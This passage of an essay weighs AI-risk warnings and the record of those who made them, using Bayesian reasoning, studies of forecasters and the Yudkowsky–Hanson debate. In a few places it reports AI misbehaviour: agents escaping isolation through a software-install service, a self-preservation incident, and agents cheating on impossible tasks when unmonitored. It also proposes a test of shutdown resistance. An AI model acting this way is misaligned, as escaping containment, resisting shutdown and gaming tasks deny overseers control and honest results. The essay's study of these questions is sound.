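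Isolation is the preparation that depends least on the form of the danger, because it makes sense to keep a powerful program away from the internet whether it is a utility maximiser, a language model or a virus. OpenAI's isolation failed because the agents could reach a shared service for installing software, which could reach the internet. A warner who had recommended strict isolation in 2008 would deserve a good mark for usefulness, even if she was wrong about everything to do with the isolated program itself.

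### What later systems could change

These marks date from October 2026, and a few results would change them a lot. The claim about utility maximisers would gain the most credit if researchers found a model that pursued the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks and gave up reward to do so. It would lose credit if Hägele and colleagues' finding, that models fail more randomly on longer tasks, still held for new models on jobs that take weeks instead of minutes.

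To test self-preservation more cleanly than the July incident did, researchers could give agents a task that is easier to finish if they accept being shut down, and record how many resist anyway. Those who gave the warnings should predict that number beforehand.

The warning that AI would exploit its objectives could deserve less credit if better grading in training fixes the problem. If OpenAI's new training makes agents stop when a task is impossible, even when nobody is monitoring them, the cheating in July was probably a fault in one company's methods. The warners' explanation will look better than this one if the cheating returns in a more elaborate form each time developers fix it.

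## What a partly correct warning says about the person who gave it

If a virologist and a fortune-teller issue the same warning in the same words, both warnings deserve the same mark for accuracy. That doesn't mean people should listen equally closely to what the two say next. Trust depends on how the warner came to be right, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

Odds that she is reliable afterwards = odds before × (chance that a reliable warner would have given this warning / chance that an unreliable one would have)

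A partly correct warning raises trust in the person who gave it only if, given what actually happened, a reliable warner was more likely than an unreliable one to say the same thing. Being right about the danger is not enough, because an unreliable warner might have been just as likely to say it.

In this invented example, disasters happen in one decade out of ten. A careful warner warns before half of them, names the right form in 60% of those warnings, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the quiet decades. An alarmist warns in 90% of decades, regardless of what is coming, and picks one of six forms at random. A judge who knows nothing about a new warner considers her equally likely to be careful or an alarmist, then watches her for one decade.

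| What happened | Chance if careful | Chance if alarmist | Judge's trust that she is careful | Chance of disaster when she next warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She warned, and it came in the form she named | 30% | 15% | 67% | 17% |
| She warned, and it came in another form | 20% | 75% | 21% | 11% |
| She warned, and nothing came | 5% | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| She said nothing, and nothing came | 95% | 10% | 90% | 31% |

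The partly correct warning lowers the judge's trust in the woman who gave it from 50% to 21%, because alarmists give such warnings far more often than careful people do. Her next warning should therefore barely move his estimate from the 10% baseline. Ten years of rightly giving no warning raise her credibility more than one fully correct warning does.

The answer changes if the unreliable warner is someone who warns at random, in only one decade in ten. Such a person would name the wrong form before about 8% of disasters. If that is the alternative, the same partly correct warning raises the judge's trust from 50% to 71%. The judge therefore has to know how often the warner speaks up, as with the man who announces a pandemic every ten years.

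### Why people who call the big one often forecast badly

Denrell and Fang (2010) studied the problem in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists. Keohane (2011) describes the survey part in *That guy who called the big one?*. Twice a year, about 50 economists forecast inflation, output and similar quantities. Denrell and Fang took the forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a result as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. They compared each economist's success at predicting extreme results with his overall accuracy.

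Economists who were better at predicting extreme results were worse forecasters overall. The economist who correctly predicted the most extreme results, six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reports that this economist's forecasts missed the actual outcomes by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came first in the survey for 2005 after he raised his inflation forecast, partly because a jeans maker had told him it couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rankings, he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

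NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single clue predict them often.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two economists each receive a clue about how far inflation will depart from normal. The clue is the true departure plus an error, and the departure and the error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average half of any clue is error, so the careful economist forecasts half of it, while the other forecasts all of it. When inflation turns out to be 2 units above normal, the careful economist will have forecast at least 2 units only about 2% of the time, and the other half the time. Yet the careful economist's average squared error over all years is 0.5, and the other's is 1. Suppose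 a judge thinks the two types are equally common and knows only that an economist forecast at least 2 units before such a surge. The judge should be 96% sure that this economist is the worse forecaster.

Daily Speculations, an investing blog, objects that Denrell and Fang used only three years of old data. It also reports a correlation of 0.53 between their measure of success at extreme forecasts and an economist's average error, and argues that this correlation follows naturally from the measure. The first objection is fair, since three years of a twice-yearly survey is a small sample. The second mostly restates Denrell and Fang's own claim that bold forecasters catch more surprises and also miss by more.

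The finding seems to have a limit, though. A correct bold forecast is a bad sign only because it suggests that the person makes many of them. If a judge knows that two people make bold forecasts equally often, the one with more hits deserves more trust.

Judging people only after disasters hides their false alarms. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) warn in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that checking forecasts only when something extreme has happened is bound to discredit skilful forecasters if the events are hard to predict. Suppose disasters happen in one decade out of ten. Someone who always says 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, and someone who always says 100% has 0.90. If the judge counts only the decades with disasters, the scores are 0.81 and 0, so always predicting disaster gets the best possible score.

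The finding applies most clearly to a person who flatly predicts a disaster, in a field where luck matters a lot, and becomes famous because it happens. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, warned of a housing bust and a nasty recession in 2006. Keohane lists three of his later misses, including predictions that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600. Oil ended the year near $80, and the index closed above 1,115. But Keohane chose these misses to make a point, and Roubini forecasts constantly, so they don't establish his error rate.

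The finding applies much less to a warner who gives a modest probability. Someone who puts the chance of a pandemic at 5% when others say 1% hasn't made a bold forecast in Denrell and Fang's sense, since she still expects it not to happen. The finding also matters less when people can check her reasoning. Molina and Rowland's reputation didn't depend on one lucky forecast, because other scientists could measure the gases they had written about. The economists in the survey forecast the same quantities year after year, so Denrell and Fang could compare their correct forecasts with their overall accuracy. Most people who warn of catastrophes leave no such record, so a judge can't tell whether they resemble the careful economist or the other one.

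### Marking two rivals against each other

When there is no baseline, one option is to compare a warner with someone who disagreed at the time. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the arrival of machine intelligence with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated again live in 2011, and the collected text is about 700 pages long.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI, perhaps built by a small team in a basement, to improve itself within weeks or even hours until it was far ahead of everything else. Hanson also thought machine intelligence would make the economy grow far faster, but he expected AIs, their owners and the economy around them to improve together, without any one project getting far ahead.

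In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, searched the text for predictions that the intervening years had tested and asked, for each one, which man's followers would have been more surprised by events. One commenter, who thought that large language models were not a route to real machine intelligence, judged the same predictions and disagreed with 1a3orn on every one.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's winner | The commenter's winner |
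|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
| Which will come first, programmed AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a little | Yudkowsky, narrowly | Draw |
| Will AIs be able to share what they have learned? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| Will improvements to one AI carry over to others? | Hardly | Yes | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
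| What will matter more for progress? | Better algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson | Yudkowsky |

On the last item, Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. 1a3orn gave the point to Hanson because progress since 2012 has used enormous and growing amounts of computing power. The commenter replied that this was only a commercial trend, and that if language models lead nowhere, the money spent on them isn't evidence of what real progress needs.

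1a3orn discussed two more questions without naming a winner. The first was whether an AI would need the knowledge that people have accumulated. The program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, which favours Yudkowsky, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, which favours Hanson. The second was whether progress would come from a few deep insights or many small ones, and the answer depends on how one reads the debate. Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson did a little better, though someone who weighted the items differently could reach anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

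Commenters who took language models seriously also changed who got credit for some points. Two of them gave Yudkowsky the point about sharing what AIs have learned, since companies mostly train each new model afresh instead of passing on what the old one knew, whereas 1a3orn had been thinking of the many tools that researchers reuse from one system to the next. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky mostly did better, because his mistakes were easier to repair than Hanson's. That judgement is about the quality of a theory, and it can't be checked by counting correct predictions.

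Yudkowsky has also claimed to have done better than Hanson. He said that AlphaGo Zero looked much more like his view of the world, and Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Yudkowsky later said that he had argued in the debate for designs that work across many subjects, and that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had expected. 1a3orn searched the debate for that argument and found similar claims about general ability, but no clear prediction that simple designs would achieve it.

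Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky does, offered to bet with him on almost any measurable trend. Yudkowsky thought they might well agree about the next few years. If so, Christiano said, Yudkowsky shouldn't point to those years later as evidence for his side. Under the baseline formula, too, neither man could earn credit against the other for predictions they shared.

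For the same reason, a debate hides what the two sides agreed on. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought in 2008 that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century. The following probabilities are invented for the two of them and a third person who had never thought much about the subject.

| Statement, taken as true | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Third person | Yudkowsky's credit against Hanson | Yudkowsky's credit against the third person |
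|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be among the world's biggest concerns by 2026 | 50% | 40% | 5% | +0.3 bits | +3.3 bits |
| Progress will depend mainly on more computing power | 20% | 50% | 20% | −1.3 bits | 0 |
| Both | | | | −1.0 bits | +3.3 bits |

Yudkowsky did worse than Hanson but much better than the third person on the same two predictions. The first comparison matters for choosing between the two men's theories of how AI will develop, while the second matters for judging whether either was worth listening to in 2008.

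### What has happened to the open question

The debate's main disagreement, over whether one AI would suddenly leave the others behind, remains unsettled. But AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI reported the same month that its systems could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that people still set the priorities. In a smaller independent test that Kirgis and colleagues published in July, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

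Yudkowsky deserves more credit than most people of 2008 for taking seriously the possibility that machines would help improve machines, but little more than Hanson, who also expected it. They differed over how sudden and how concentrated the improvement would be, and on both points the evidence so far leans towards Hanson. Several companies are making this kind of progress at once. Between August 2025 and September 2026 the best score on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch gives for the period since 2024.

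Hanson's lead on this question is small, because Yudkowsky also expects things to look fairly ordinary until shortly before the end. If Yudkowsky's view gave a 70% chance to steady, shared progress up to now and Hanson's gave 90%, Hanson's lead is less than 0.4 bits. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is also fast, even if it hasn't shown up in the index yet. The evidence would shift sharply towards Yudkowsky if one company's models began to pull away from the others and the gap kept widening because of work the models had done on themselves.

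### Weighing the whole record

Yudkowsky came to think that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people deciding how much weight to give this opinion should look at Yudkowsky's whole record, which he called "at best fairly mixed". As a young man Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon drive humanity extinct, and he later expected his own team to have a good chance of building human-level AI by about 2010. Garfinkel thought that these and other examples showed a habit of dramatic and overconfident prediction, and concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

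Critics answered that some of the examples were weaker than they looked. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote up to 2001, and the forecast about his own team gave a range from 2005 to 2020 and was presented as only a guess.

Others objected to how Garfinkel had chosen his examples. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* calls them "cherry-picked" in a heading, and a commenter on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* asked why anyone would publish examples they knew were misleading. Garfinkel explained afterwards that he had read a lot of Yudkowsky's old writing, formed an impression and used the first examples that came to mind. He had decided against a full count because it would take too long.

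How the predictions are selected matters a lot. Suppose a reliable thinker and an unreliable one have each made 40 bold predictions, and the reliable thinker was wrong in 20% of his and the unreliable one in 60%.

| How a critic finds four wrong predictions | Chance if reliable | Chance if unreliable | Trust, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches all 40 for mistakes | 97% | Almost 100% | 49% |
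| Picks four at random, and all are wrong | 0.16% | 13% | 1% |

A critic looking for mistakes would find four in almost anybody's record, so finding them is hardly evidence. Garfinkel's best reply is that each of his examples was close to the belief that guided Yudkowsky's work at the time, and that few people in their early twenties found an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone. If a man has had only five or six guiding beliefs about technology, three or four bad ones are a serious matter. But Garfinkel considered claiming that these were the main ones, and dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it.

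Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a different objection. He said that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with clean records got them by making no large claims. On his view, we should use other people's opinions mainly to decide which arguments to take seriously, and Yudkowsky has been among the best sources in the world for that purpose. Yudkowsky's overconfidence is, on this view, a reason to correct his numbers but not to ignore his ideas.

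Rohin Shah replied that the numbers matter to people who must make decisions now. If AI is 95% certain to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic can make a difference in only one case out of 20. At 50%, it can do so in one case out of two, so the same project is worth ten times as much. Ngo would have people divide their money and effort among several theories of the danger instead of calculating everything from one person's estimate. This reduces the effect of any single number, but somebody still has to set the shares.

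Garfinkel argued that originality is a separate skill from calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. He imagined someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, though not nearly to 50%. She may have noticed something they had missed, but that doesn't make her estimate better than theirs. Similarly, he argued that the first people to take a laboratory origin for COVID-19 seriously are not necessarily the best judges of whether it is true.

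When Yudkowsky pointed to his correct predictions about AI, one critic objected that only forecasts with probabilities and clear outcomes count as a track record. A defender noticed that the critic had applied this standard unevenly, having approved of Garfinkel's essay, which relied on predictions just as loosely worded. A judge can accept loosely worded predictions as evidence, but one who counts the failures has to count the successes too.

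Ngo is probably right that Yudkowsky's arguments matter more than his record to someone deciding what to read or which dangers to study, since she can check the arguments herself. Someone who can't check them and needs a probability has to rely mostly on the record. She would want a list of every confident prediction Yudkowsky made, with the share that came true, so that she could estimate how often he is right when he says he is 95% sure. Garfinkel's essay lists only the failures, and Yudkowsky's defenders mostly cite the successes.
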